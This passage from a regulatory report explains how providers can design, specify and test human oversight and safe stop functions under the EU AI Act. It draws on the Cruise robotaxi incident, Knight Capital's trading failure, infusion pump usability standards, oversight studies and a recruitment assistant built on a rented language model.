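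The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety engineer, points out that the term is an overstatement, because it means only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over makes sense for a car with a failing sensor on a quiet road, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. Emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car exactly where it was.

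Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. His follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), says that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. The wait might have been short, since the remote staff connected within five seconds. According to Cruise's interview notes, which the law firm could not verify, one of the remote staff had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps.

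Waiting also has risks, because a stationary car blocks the road and another driver may run into it. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that held up traffic, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. But Cruise could have made the car wait only after collisions with something other than a vehicle, since its collision software already treated any such object as a possible person.

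A stop button would not have prevented the dragging. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, while Exponent cites research in which most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard in front of them. Someone watching live could at best have shortened the manoeuvre. The better safeguard is for the car to stay still after such a collision until a person allows it to move.

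### Specifying the safe state

A provider should write down what the system must do when it halts in each foreseeable situation. For a robotaxi, part of that specification might look like this. (The entries are illustrative.)

| Situation | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault on a quiet road | Parked at the kerb |
| Possible contact with a person | Stationary until someone confirms where everybody is |
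| Stopped on a railway crossing | Clear of the tracks |
| Battery fire | Stationary, with the doors unlocked |

Cruise's filing lists five levels of technical fault, with several kinds of stop among the responses, which range from finishing the day's work to pulling over or stopping quickly in the lane. But the choice of stop after a collision depended on the software's own assessment of what had happened, and that assessment was wrong. The specification should therefore also require the software to assume the worst case when it has detected a collision with a possible person but has only poor data on where that person is.

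It should also state how long the halt remains safe and who may end it. A car can safely wait on a city street for a few minutes while someone checks underneath, but probably not overnight.

### How machine builders define a stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column of the table below applies the same idea to software that decides benefit claims, which the standard does not cover.

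| Category | Machine | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | Cuts the link to payments and letters, even in the middle of a batch |
| 1 | Brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power | Completes or cancels the current step, then closes the link |
| 2 | Brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on | Stops deciding, but keeps files and logs available |

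A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is not always the safest choice. A heavy saw blade may spin for longer without power than under active braking, and a robot arm that needs its motors to hold up a load may drop it.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only stop categories 0 and 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. A single human action must trigger the stop, which takes priority over the machine's other functions. The stop command stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine by itself. Cruise's car had no such rule for its first stop, which ended automatically. The standard also treats the emergency stop as a back-up to other protection, so a manufacturer can't leave the guard off a saw because the saw has an emergency stop.

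The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), turns similar principles into law and is due to apply from January 2027. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. If a normal stop leaves the power on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor the stopped condition and maintain it.

The regulation also has a rule for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, according to a guide for manufacturers by HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment. According to *Forced to act* in the trade magazine Computer&Automation, the supervisor must also be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a position where it poses no further danger. The regulation allows these actions only if the supervisor can see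 the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

A remote "move to a safe position" command is risky if the supervisor can't see what is in the way. In San Francisco, a side camera showed the woman's lower legs from the impact to the final stop, but a supervisor would still have needed time to look at the image before the car moved.

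### How Article 14 may reach cars and machines

In July 2026, machinery was moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where road vehicles have been from the start. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Article 14 is not one of them.

The legislation specific to these products can still include Article 14's requirements. For vehicles, the AI Act amended the type-approval laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules on AI safety components, though this leaves it considerable freedom. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already cover the kind of manoeuvre Cruise's car attempted.

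The Commission has a stronger duty for machinery. The amending regulation requires it to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation and ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected". The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a consistent level of protection. It is not yet clear how closely they will follow the AI Act's wording on stopping in a safe state. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on standards cited under the AI Act, so the draft standard on human oversight could also matter to tractor makers.

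### Cancelling every order at once

Software that trades shares can do enormous financial damage before anyone understands what is happening, even though it can't injure anyone by moving. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a broker lost more than $460 million this way.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012, a setting that Knight had reused for the new code activated the old function. It no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

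Knight had some controls, but they were in the wrong places. It checked orders before they reached the faulty router and did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen showed no limits, raised no alarm and could not block orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

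Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, so the router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. With a clear rule to disconnect the router before diagnosing the fault, they would not have had to experiment on a live system.

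Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could not cancel only the affected ones. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, at once, though the firm doesn't need one button connected to every system. That is also a sensible way to read "a similar procedure" in Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act.

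Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made, so the regulation adds other controls. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee re-enables it. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and must have a plan for the orders and positions that remain.

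These duties fall on the firm that uses the software, even if another firm wrote it, while the AI Act makes the provider responsible for the stop function.

### A benefits system that keeps paying

Suppose a public authority uses AI software to decide new benefit claims and annual renewals. The software issues routine decisions without waiting for an official and sends the results to the payment system. Like AESIA's welfare example, it falls under Annex III, so Article 14(4)(e) will apply to it directly.

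The simplest stop button would switch everything off, including the instructions to pay. If an official pressed it on the last day of the month, thousands of families unaffected by the fault might be unable to pay their rent, so the halt would hardly be safe. The provider should instead specify what happens to each kind of case when the system stops.

| Case at the moment of the halt | Safe treatment |
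|---|---|
| Existing benefit, no new decision | Keep paying the last confirmed amount |
| Renewal due | Extend the old amount until an official decides |
| New award, not yet paid | Hold it briefly; an official checks urgent cases first |
| Refusal or reduction, not yet in effect | Hold it and keep paying any existing benefit |
| Decision already in effect since the fault began | Put it on a list for review |
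| New claim | Send it to an official |

Paying the old amount may overpay some people. The authority may be able to recover the excess later, though this can also cause hardship. A payment that arrives after an eviction, however, can't undo it. National law has to permit such provisional payments, so the provider should ask the authority whether it does before finalising the design.

Manual processing also has limits. If the software makes 40 decisions a minute, it makes 19,200 in an eight-hour day. At 15 minutes a case, officials would need 4,800 hours, or a full day's work from 600 people, and few authorities can spare that many. The halted state may therefore be safe for two days but not for two months, and the instructions for use should say so. They should also tell the authority to plan in advance which cases to handle first, starting with people who have no other income.

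The log has to keep recording during the halt and remain intact afterwards. Otherwise, a technician who restarts a server to clear the fault could erase the evidence of its cause. The log should also record when the halt happened and who ordered it.

### From fault to halt

The number of decisions made between a fault and the halt is the rate of decisions multiplied by the time between the two. Suppose a faulty update takes effect at 10:00. The first alert appears eight minutes later, an official needs three minutes to understand it and one to decide, and the halt takes effect after another 30 seconds. That makes 12.5 minutes:

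40 decisions a minute × 12.5 minutes = 500 decisions

At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 125 hours, or about three working days for five officials.

Making the halt take effect in one second instead of 30 would prevent about 19 decisions, while cutting the time to the first alert from eight minutes to four would prevent 160. A provider with a limited budget should therefore improve detection before it makes the halt button faster.

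A delay before decisions take effect, as in the call-screening example, helps even more. If the software holds every letter and payment instruction for an hour, all 500 decisions are still waiting when the official halts the system. The review takes just as long, but no family has received a wrong refusal and nothing needs reversing. An hour's delay to a renewal would normally do no harm.

Some faults are still too fast for people to catch, so an automatic limit has to act first. If the software normally refuses 20 claims in 100, the provider could set the limit to pause new decisions whenever refusals reach 40 in the last 100. If a fault made the software refuse every claim, the limit would act after about 25 decisions, or in less than 40 seconds.

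The first limit would often miss a fault that raised the refusal rate only to 30%. Over 500 decisions, that fault would produce about 150 refusals instead of 100. A second limit of 140 refusals in the last 500 decisions would usually catch it, but only after most of those decisions had been made. The provider should test both limits on past data, because real claims arrive in clusters, and a factory closure or a change in the law can shift the refusal rate without any fault.

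The limit should only pause the system and alert an official, who then decides whether to resume. The trading rules require this arrangement after repeated executions, and Cruise's car lacked it.

### Who may stop it, and who may restart it

Any official assigned to oversee the benefits system should be able to pause new decisions without asking a manager. Payments continue during a pause, so a mistaken one causes only some delay. If the stop cut off payments, the authority would understandably reserve it for a director, who might be unavailable when the fault appeared. A well-designed safe state therefore lets the authority give more people access to the stop button.

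If the software works overnight, somebody has to be on call, or it should hold its decisions until the office opens. The European Commission's trading rules require compliance staff to be in contact at all times with someone who can use the kill function, unless they have direct access to it themselves.

Officials also need to be able to stop only part of the system, such as decisions on one type of benefit, decisions in one district, or refusals. A partial stop keeps the parts that work running, but the official has to know which part is faulty. At Knight, the suspicious positions had built up in an account that mixed several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. An official who doesn't know the cause should first pause all new decisions, then restart each part once someone has checked it.

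To keep the stop independent of the AI, the provider could put a separate gate between the decision software and the systems that send letters and payments. The gate would release new decisions only while it received a regular signal from the monitoring software, so it would close if the monitoring crashed. Existing payments would run through another route, so a closed gate could not interrupt them. The gate has to come after every component that can fail, because a check placed before a faulty component cannot catch its errors, as Knight found.

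The stop should not depend entirely on the AI's assessment of the situation either. Cruise's software never recognised that a person was under the car. A check on the wheels' rotation ended the manoeuvre without needing to detect a person. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The refusal limit similarly counts results without relying on the software to recognise its own errors.

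Restarting should be harder than stopping. Before the software resumes, someone should identify the cause and test the corrected version on old cases, including the ones it got wrong. A second person who did not make the repair should then approve the restart. The software could begin with a few hundred decisions that officials confirm individually, and return to full speed only if those are sound. Decisions held during the halt must not go out automatically when the software restarts, or the errors that the halt caught would go out with them.

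All this needs regular practice. Trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year and must also test that their controls can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A provider of benefits software could supply a test copy in which the authority introduces a fault without telling the officials on duty when it will appear. The authority would measure how long the officials take to notice the fault and halt the system, then check that payments continue and that the list of affected cases is complete. If they take 30 minutes instead of 12.5, the authority must expect to review 1,200 decisions, and either the alerts or the staffing must change.

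## Medical pumps and the testing of interfaces with real users

A drill can reveal that officials take 30 minutes to halt a faulty system, but only after the system has started deciding real cases. Makers of medical devices try to find such problems before sale by watching people use the product. The history of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate, shows why. These pumps were conventional machines sold in the US and fell outside the AI Act, but AI providers can use the same tests.

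### Controls that invited mistakes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths among them. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period, 14 of them in the most serious class. A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and American hospitals had an estimated two million pumps. But the FDA concluded that many of the events stemmed from deficient design and engineering, which could also contribute to users' mistakes.

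FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a pump with its "Start Infusion" key right beside the "Power" key. A nurse who meant to start treatment could switch the pump off, and sometimes then had to re-enter the settings. Another pump displayed the message "Volume in the syringe is inadequate to deliver the programmed dose. PRESS CONFIRM." The nurse couldn't tell whether pressing the key would acknowledge the warning or approve the settings. An AI system with one "confirm" button below both a recommendation and a warning would create the same ambiguity.

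Some Cardinal Health pumps registered a single keystroke as two. In a notice titled *Human Error?*, the company warned that an intended 4.8 millilitres an hour could become 44.8. It told staff to check every setting and said it would send warning labels. The labels could not stop the keypad from doubling digits, so a busy nurse still had to notice the extra 4.

The FDA had been dealing with pump failures case by case, and the same problems kept recurring. In April 2010 it proposed that manufacturers submit more design information before sale and test each pump for the setting where people would use it, such as a hospital or a home. It also offered to analyse their software code for errors. The FDA later reported success in carrying out its plans, but this does not show that fewer patients came to harm.

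### Why design comes before warnings

Pressing "Power" instead of "Start" is a "use error". FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines this as an action or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, and causes or could cause harm. Errors caused solely by device failure are excluded. The definition does not assign fault, so the manufacturer can't dismiss a use error by blaming the user. Sabotage and recklessness are classed separately as "abnormal use", which design cannot reasonably control.

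FDA's preferred remedy is to design the hazard out, for example by moving the two keys apart. Next come protective measures in the device, such as requiring a second press before the pump switches off during an infusion. Manuals, warnings and training come last because people have to remember them and can forget what they learned, and the manual may not be at hand. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026 with new definitions but did not change its core expectations, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

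Article 9(5) of the AI Act follows a similar order. But one of FDA's examples of safe design is to automate tasks that people often get wrong by hand. A provider who applied that advice to every task would remove the human overseer. Automation makes sense for converting pounds to kilograms, but not for the judgement that Article 14 reserves for a person.

### From a list of users to a final test

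The international standard for this work is IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020). To illustrate its steps, suppose a provider develops AI software for intensive care that controls a pump delivering a drug to raise blood pressure. The software makes small changes to the rate by itself, but a nurse must confirm larger ones. (In AESIA's insulin pump example, by contrast, a doctor validates every dose.) In the EU, the provider's software would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

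The provider first describes the users and where they work. The nurses may look after two patients each, wear gloves and work at night, and some may be new to the ward. The provider then identifies the parts of the interface that affect safety, the errors users could make with them, and the known or foreseeable hazards, including those of similar products.

From these it writes hazardous use scenarios, which describe how ordinary actions can lead to harm. For example, a colleague lowers the bed by 20 centimetres while the pressure sensor stays on its stand, so the reading is about 15 points too low. The software recommends a large increase in the drug, the nurse confirms it, and the patient's blood pressure becomes dangerously high.

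The provider also selects the scenarios for the final test. The FDA advises manufacturers to weigh the severity of harm more heavily than its probability, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate. Many use errors are discovered only when somebody tries the device.

Next, the provider specifies the interface and plans how to evaluate it. For the lowered bed, it could require the confirmation screen to prompt the user to check that the sensor is level with the heart. It then tests early versions, perhaps beginning with paper sketches. Participants may think aloud and the designers may interrupt them, since the purpose is to find faults while they are still easy to fix.

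The final validation uses the finished design. The FDA wants realistic conditions, including distractions or dim light where these matter, and participants who represent the real users. Participants may consult the manual if they would have it at work, but nobody may tell them to. They may no longer think aloud, because nurses don't do so at work. Afterwards, the testers ask them about every error and near miss.

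In a hypothetical case from the FDA, three participants start flushing a pump's tubing before disconnecting it from the patient. Two others follow the correct order but say in interviews that the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and finds no errors in a second test. A success rate alone would not have shown the two near misses, and the interviews also produced ideas for the new screen.

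Under IEC 62366-1, a device's usability is presumed acceptable with respect to safety if its maker has followed the standard's process, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. This presumption does not establish conformity with Article 14.

### What 15 participants can reveal

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects a share p of users, the probability that one participant does not encounter it is 1 − p. The probability that none of n participants does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The problem therefore appears at least once with probability

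1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a problem that affects 10% of users, a test with 15 people gives 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

| Users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

Such a test is good at finding common problems but not at ruling out rare ones. Even if all 15 participants succeed, up to 18% of users could plausibly still fail. The provider would need about 300 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in 100.

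The FDA warns against relying on formulas of this kind because people differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem. Suppose a quarter of nurses work nights and 40% of those night nurses misread the screen in dim light, so the problem affects 10% of all nurses. Testing 15 night nurses in dim light would almost certainly reveal it, but testing 15 day nurses in a bright room would not. The choice of participants and test conditions can therefore matter more than the number of participants.

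To support the figure of 15, FDA cites a 2003 experiment by Faulkner with 60 users of a computer program. Samples of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. These results look better than the table's, but they count only problems that appeared among the 60 users. A problem that affects one user in 500 would probably not have appeared, so missing it would not have lowered a sample's percentage.

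### Tests for the five oversight abilities

A provider can write a scenario for each point of Article 14(4) in the same way. The illustrative entries below continue the blood-pressure example.

| Point | Hazardous scenario | Task for the nurse | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | A loose cable freezes the pressure reading, and the software keeps using it | Care for a second patient while overseeing the system | Notices within two minutes and takes over the rate |
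| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Someone lowers the bed, and the software asks for too much of the drug | Decide on ten requests, two of which rest on false readings | Checks the sensor, declines both and confirms the other eight |
| (c) Interpret the output | "85%" means 85% of the maximum rate, but looks like a chance of recovery | Explain the figure and the next step | Says that the rate is near its limit and calls the doctor |
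| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | The nurse lowers the rate, and the software raises it again | Set a rate by hand and keep it for 15 minutes | The rate holds, and she can say who controls it |
| (e) Intervene or stop | The rate swings wildly, and switching off the pump would cut off the drug | Stop the automatic control | Halts the software within ten seconds while the pump runs at a preset safe rate |

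The provider must base the time limits on how long a patient can tolerate the wrong rate. It should also set the criteria before the test. Otherwise, if most nurses take four minutes to notice the frozen reading, the provider will be tempted to decide that four minutes is acceptable.

Under FDA's guidance, the final test should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could eliminate or reduce, so the fact that 14 of 15 nurses passed doesn't decide whether the design is acceptable. FDA accepts some remaining errors. In another of its examples, participants skip the disinfectant wipe before a finger-prick blood test although they have read the warning, because "that's just not how I do it". Redesigning the meter would hardly change this, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. A provider could try the same argument for nurses who knowingly confirm requests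 without checking them, but it would first have to show that better designs, such as asking for the nurse's own rate before showing the software's, don't help.

For point (b), the provider also needs a comparison group of nurses who work without the software's advice, as in the mammogram case.

### Where pumps are a poor model for AI

A badly placed key is always in the same place, and any test participant may press it. An AI system's errors are rarer and less regular. If one request in 200 is wrong and each of 15 nurses handles 20 requests, the test will contain an average of only 1.5 wrong requests. The provider therefore has to plant errors, as in the mammogram experiments, but participants are more likely to expect errors when they are frequent.

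The errors also vary. A nurse who spots the lowered bed may not notice that the software misreads patients with an irregular heartbeat. A test with fifteen nurses and two planted errors covers only a tiny sample of possible errors, and the provider picked them. Suppose nurses would miss one in ten types of error. If the provider chose two types at random, the chance of including one that nurses miss would be only 1 − 0.9², or 19%, even with a hundred nurses. A provider with a fixed budget should therefore spend some of it on more scenarios instead of more participants.

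Updates are the most serious difficulty. Guidance that FDA issued in May 2026 lets manufacturers of modified devices offer a rationale instead of a new validation test, even where the change affects critical tasks. The rationale should include objective evidence that the existing risk controls remain effective (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). Such evidence may be simple to provide for a pump with a new casing. But new AI software can make its mistakes with different patients even if every screen stays the same, so an unchanged interface would be weak evidence. The provider would have to compare the errors of the old and new versions and repeat the user test when a new type of error appears. Gaube and colleagues count shorter development cycles among the features that make AI harder to oversee than earlier automation, and frequent releases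 leave little time for such tests.

Finally, a pump test has a right answer because the prescription specifies the rate, but two experienced doctors may disagree about what the AI should have proposed. In that case, the provider has to restrict the test to clear errors or have a panel agree on the acceptable answers beforehand.

### Lessons from aviation and medical device law

Aircraft designers have long had to plan for errors by skilled people working with automation. CS 25.1302, part of the EU's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, requires manufacturers to show that trained flight crews can do their tasks safely with the equipment they use from their seats. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make in good faith.

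That last requirement goes beyond Article 14(4), which concerns people correcting the system and does not expressly cover their own mistakes. A nurse who overrides the software may type 48 instead of 4.8. Under the aviation approach, the screen would make the mistake obvious and easy to undo. The comparison has limits, since airline pilots train on each type of aircraft and have their skills checked regularly, while a nurse may get an hour's introduction to a pump.

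Aviation guidance also matches the amount of evaluation to the equipment. A familiar instrument may need only a comparison with an approved one, while a system that is new, complex or closely connected to others gets more scrutiny and may need simulator tests. An AI provider could use the same idea to decide which updates justify a new user test.

In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover human factors, technical assurance and ethics, both for AI that assists people and for AI that works with them as a team. Aviation is in Section B of Annex I, so Article 14 does not apply to aircraft directly, but the proposal is meant to bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation's own rules.

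The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which bring together national representatives, issued joint guidance in June 2025. It treats medical device law and the AI Act as complementary, and a manufacturer can combine the documentation and quality management for both. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider users' training and surroundings. The pump's provider could therefore include the same user tests in its documentation for both laws.

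A conventional usability test establishes whether a nurse can set the rate she wants. Article 14 also requires that she be able to recognise when the software's rate is wrong, so one set is enough only if it covers both questions. The guidance also predates the 2026 amendments, which leave open how much of Article 14 will apply to medical devices.

### Checklists and experiments

Providers in fields without a tradition of user testing might prefer to assess their oversight measures with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper without experiments, compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button, whether overseers have had training and whether they have been told about automation bias. In an empirical test, people would oversee the system for a set time, and testers would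 record whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and correct wrong outputs.

Checklists are quick and cheap, and different assessors should reach much the same answers. But an infusion pump with its "Start" key beside "Power" could pass a checklist because it has both keys and the manual describes them. Adding questions doesn't fully solve this. The paper points out that a list could grow without end, even covering how long a shift may last, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the assessment.

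Experiments come closer to showing whether oversight is effective, as Article 14(1) requires, but they are expensive. If nurses and doctors both oversee the blood-pressure software, the FDA's minimum comes to 30 participants. Two-hour sessions would take 60 hours of clinical staff time, not counting analysis. The provider also needs people who know how to design such studies, and results from one hospital may not hold in another. Comparing several designs may require several studies. A small company could hardly afford to repeat this after every update.

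The paper also warns that without concrete standards, a provider could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. This is a good reason to write down scenarios and pass criteria in advance. As a compromise, the paper suggests running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as with the two keys, so it seems better to choose the method by the type of question. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the stop function exists and that the log records overrides. When the hazard is severe, only a test can answer a question about behaviour, such as whether a nurse notices a frozen reading while she is busy with another patient.

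### What a short test finds

Even a small test can show that users fundamentally misunderstand their task. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. All four groups began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon realized they could not finish this way, and many felt frustrated or useless.

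One participant blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits. The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that nobody would feel obliged to check every answer. Others added filters for borderline cases or showed where the AI was least confident. From these ideas and research on job design, Faas and colleagues derived 12 points for designers to consider, including clear roles, varied work and contact with colleagues.

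The workshops did not test whether any of the paper designs helped people catch errors, and some of the ideas could be harmful. Two groups wanted a friendly, human-like AI to talk to, which the researchers note may increase bias. Removing the accept button is also unsuitable where a person must approve each output, as with the larger changes to the blood-pressure drug.

### What takes months to show

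*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes three months of real oversight, in which eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The assistant was probably not a high-risk system, because it helped with exercises and the tutors did the grading, but the tutors' work resembles the periodic review that many deployers will need.

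The tutors had few complaints about the workload or their freedom to organise it. They disliked the repetition and, above all, not knowing whether their comments changed anything. They brought up the oversight task less and less in their weekly meetings. From week 9 they had a new interface that let them filter conversations, share interesting cases, save cases for later, message students and get feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

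The tutors liked the filter, which let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight felt more competent, and the other felt no change. But the work remained repetitive, and all but one rated their connection with other people as unchanged or worse. The researchers suspect that the sharing page made them notice the connection they were missing.

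The new interface did not remove the doubt about whether their comments mattered, because the comments had changed the assistant only once. The lecturer sensibly wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, but the interface could not show effects that the comments had not had. A provider whose overseers report anomalies should therefore tell them what happened to each report, and someone must have the authority and time to act on it.

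The tutors also could not learn from the interface what counted as a good answer. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors asked for a common standard so that the results would be fair. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display such a standard or help people discuss it, but that the teaching team, deployer or provider has to set it.

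The study had only eight participants and no control group. The tutors used the new interface for about three weeks near the end of term, when they had other work. The study examined how they experienced the job and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so it can't show that a more satisfying interface makes oversight more accurate. But it reveals problems that a two-hour validation test would probably miss, because participants in a short test are fresh and have no reason to wonder whether last month's comments made a difference.

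Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but the researchers also caution against relying on this to make the work more rewarding. An overseer who learns the subject from the system may become less able to judge it independently.

The provider of the blood-pressure software could repeat two or three of its test scenarios with the same nurses after three months of normal work, using a simulated patient. If the nurses now take five minutes to notice the frozen reading instead of two, the original test result no longer reflects the oversight patients receive. The provider could then interview the nurses to find out whether they have forgotten their training, grown tired of false warnings or concluded that nobody reads their reports, because each problem needs a different remedy.

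## A recruitment assistant built on a general-purpose model

Repeating a user test after three months shows whether the overseers have changed. In some products, the system may also have changed without the provider's knowledge, because another firm owns its most important component.

Suppose a software company sells an assistant for recruiters. The assistant reads applications, compares them with the job description, rates each applicant and explains each rating in a few sentences. It also works as an AI agent, emailing applicants, booking interviews and updating the employer's database by itself. The reading and writing are done by a general-purpose language model that the company rents from a supplier. Annex III covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so the assistant is high-risk.

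*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a similar case, which the researchers worked through with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a toolkit of 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for providers. The questions have no pass marks, and the researchers have yet to evaluate them in user studies, but they give a good idea of what an inspector might ask. The system in the paper only produces a shortlist, whereas this assistant can also take actions.

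### Who the provider is

The software company is the provider of the high-risk system, even though it did not develop the model. The employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer. The model supplier has its own duties but does not have to make the assistant comply with Article 14.

An employer that buys the assistant becomes its provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on the assistant, although a contract may divide the work differently. The employer also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Connecting the assistant to a cheaper language model that the company never tested would probably qualify.

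The third route is the easiest to take by accident. An employer that has a general chatbot rank its applicants changes the chatbot's intended purpose, and may become the provider of a high-risk system. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the 2026 amendments then require the chatbot's original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

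However, a disclaimer will not always protect the chatbot's provider. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A firm that forbids recruitment in its terms of service but demonstrates CV ranking in its instructions may have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

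### What the supplier must disclose

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model supplier to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. These items don't show how well the model assesses a particular job application, such as one from a Portuguese nurse with a three-year career break.

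A fuller file under Annex XI includes the training method and the reasons for important design choices, but only the AI Office and national authorities can ask for it. Punzi and colleagues argue that this leaves the provider responsible for an assessment it lacks the evidence to complete. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives suppliers a standard documentation form, but the code is voluntary and largely keeps the same division between what authorities see and what customers see.

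The company can argue that Annex XII is only a minimum and that the duty to enable compliance goes further. Gardhouse and colleagues argue this for information about discrimination. Their reading is reasonable, but Article 53(1)(b) also protects trade secrets, so a supplier can invoke that protection in response.

If the company uses an open-source model, it may receive less paperwork, because Article 53 exempts suppliers of such models from this documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. But the company can run the model on its own computers, keep it unchanged and examine its internal calculations.

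Article 25(4) offers another way to fill the gap. It requires the company and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply. For this assistant, a useful agreement would cover at least the following:

- whether the supplier permits use in recruitment, and under what conditions
- a fixed version of the model, with several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it
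- early access to the next version for testing
- prompt reports of newly discovered faults
- help with reconstructing what happened after an incident

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. They also point out that model suppliers have far more bargaining power than most of their customers. A small company that is offered only standard terms must decide whether those terms let it meet Article 14. If they do not, it needs another supplier or a more limited assistant, because the contract does not reduce its duties as provider.

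### Which authority supervises the assistant

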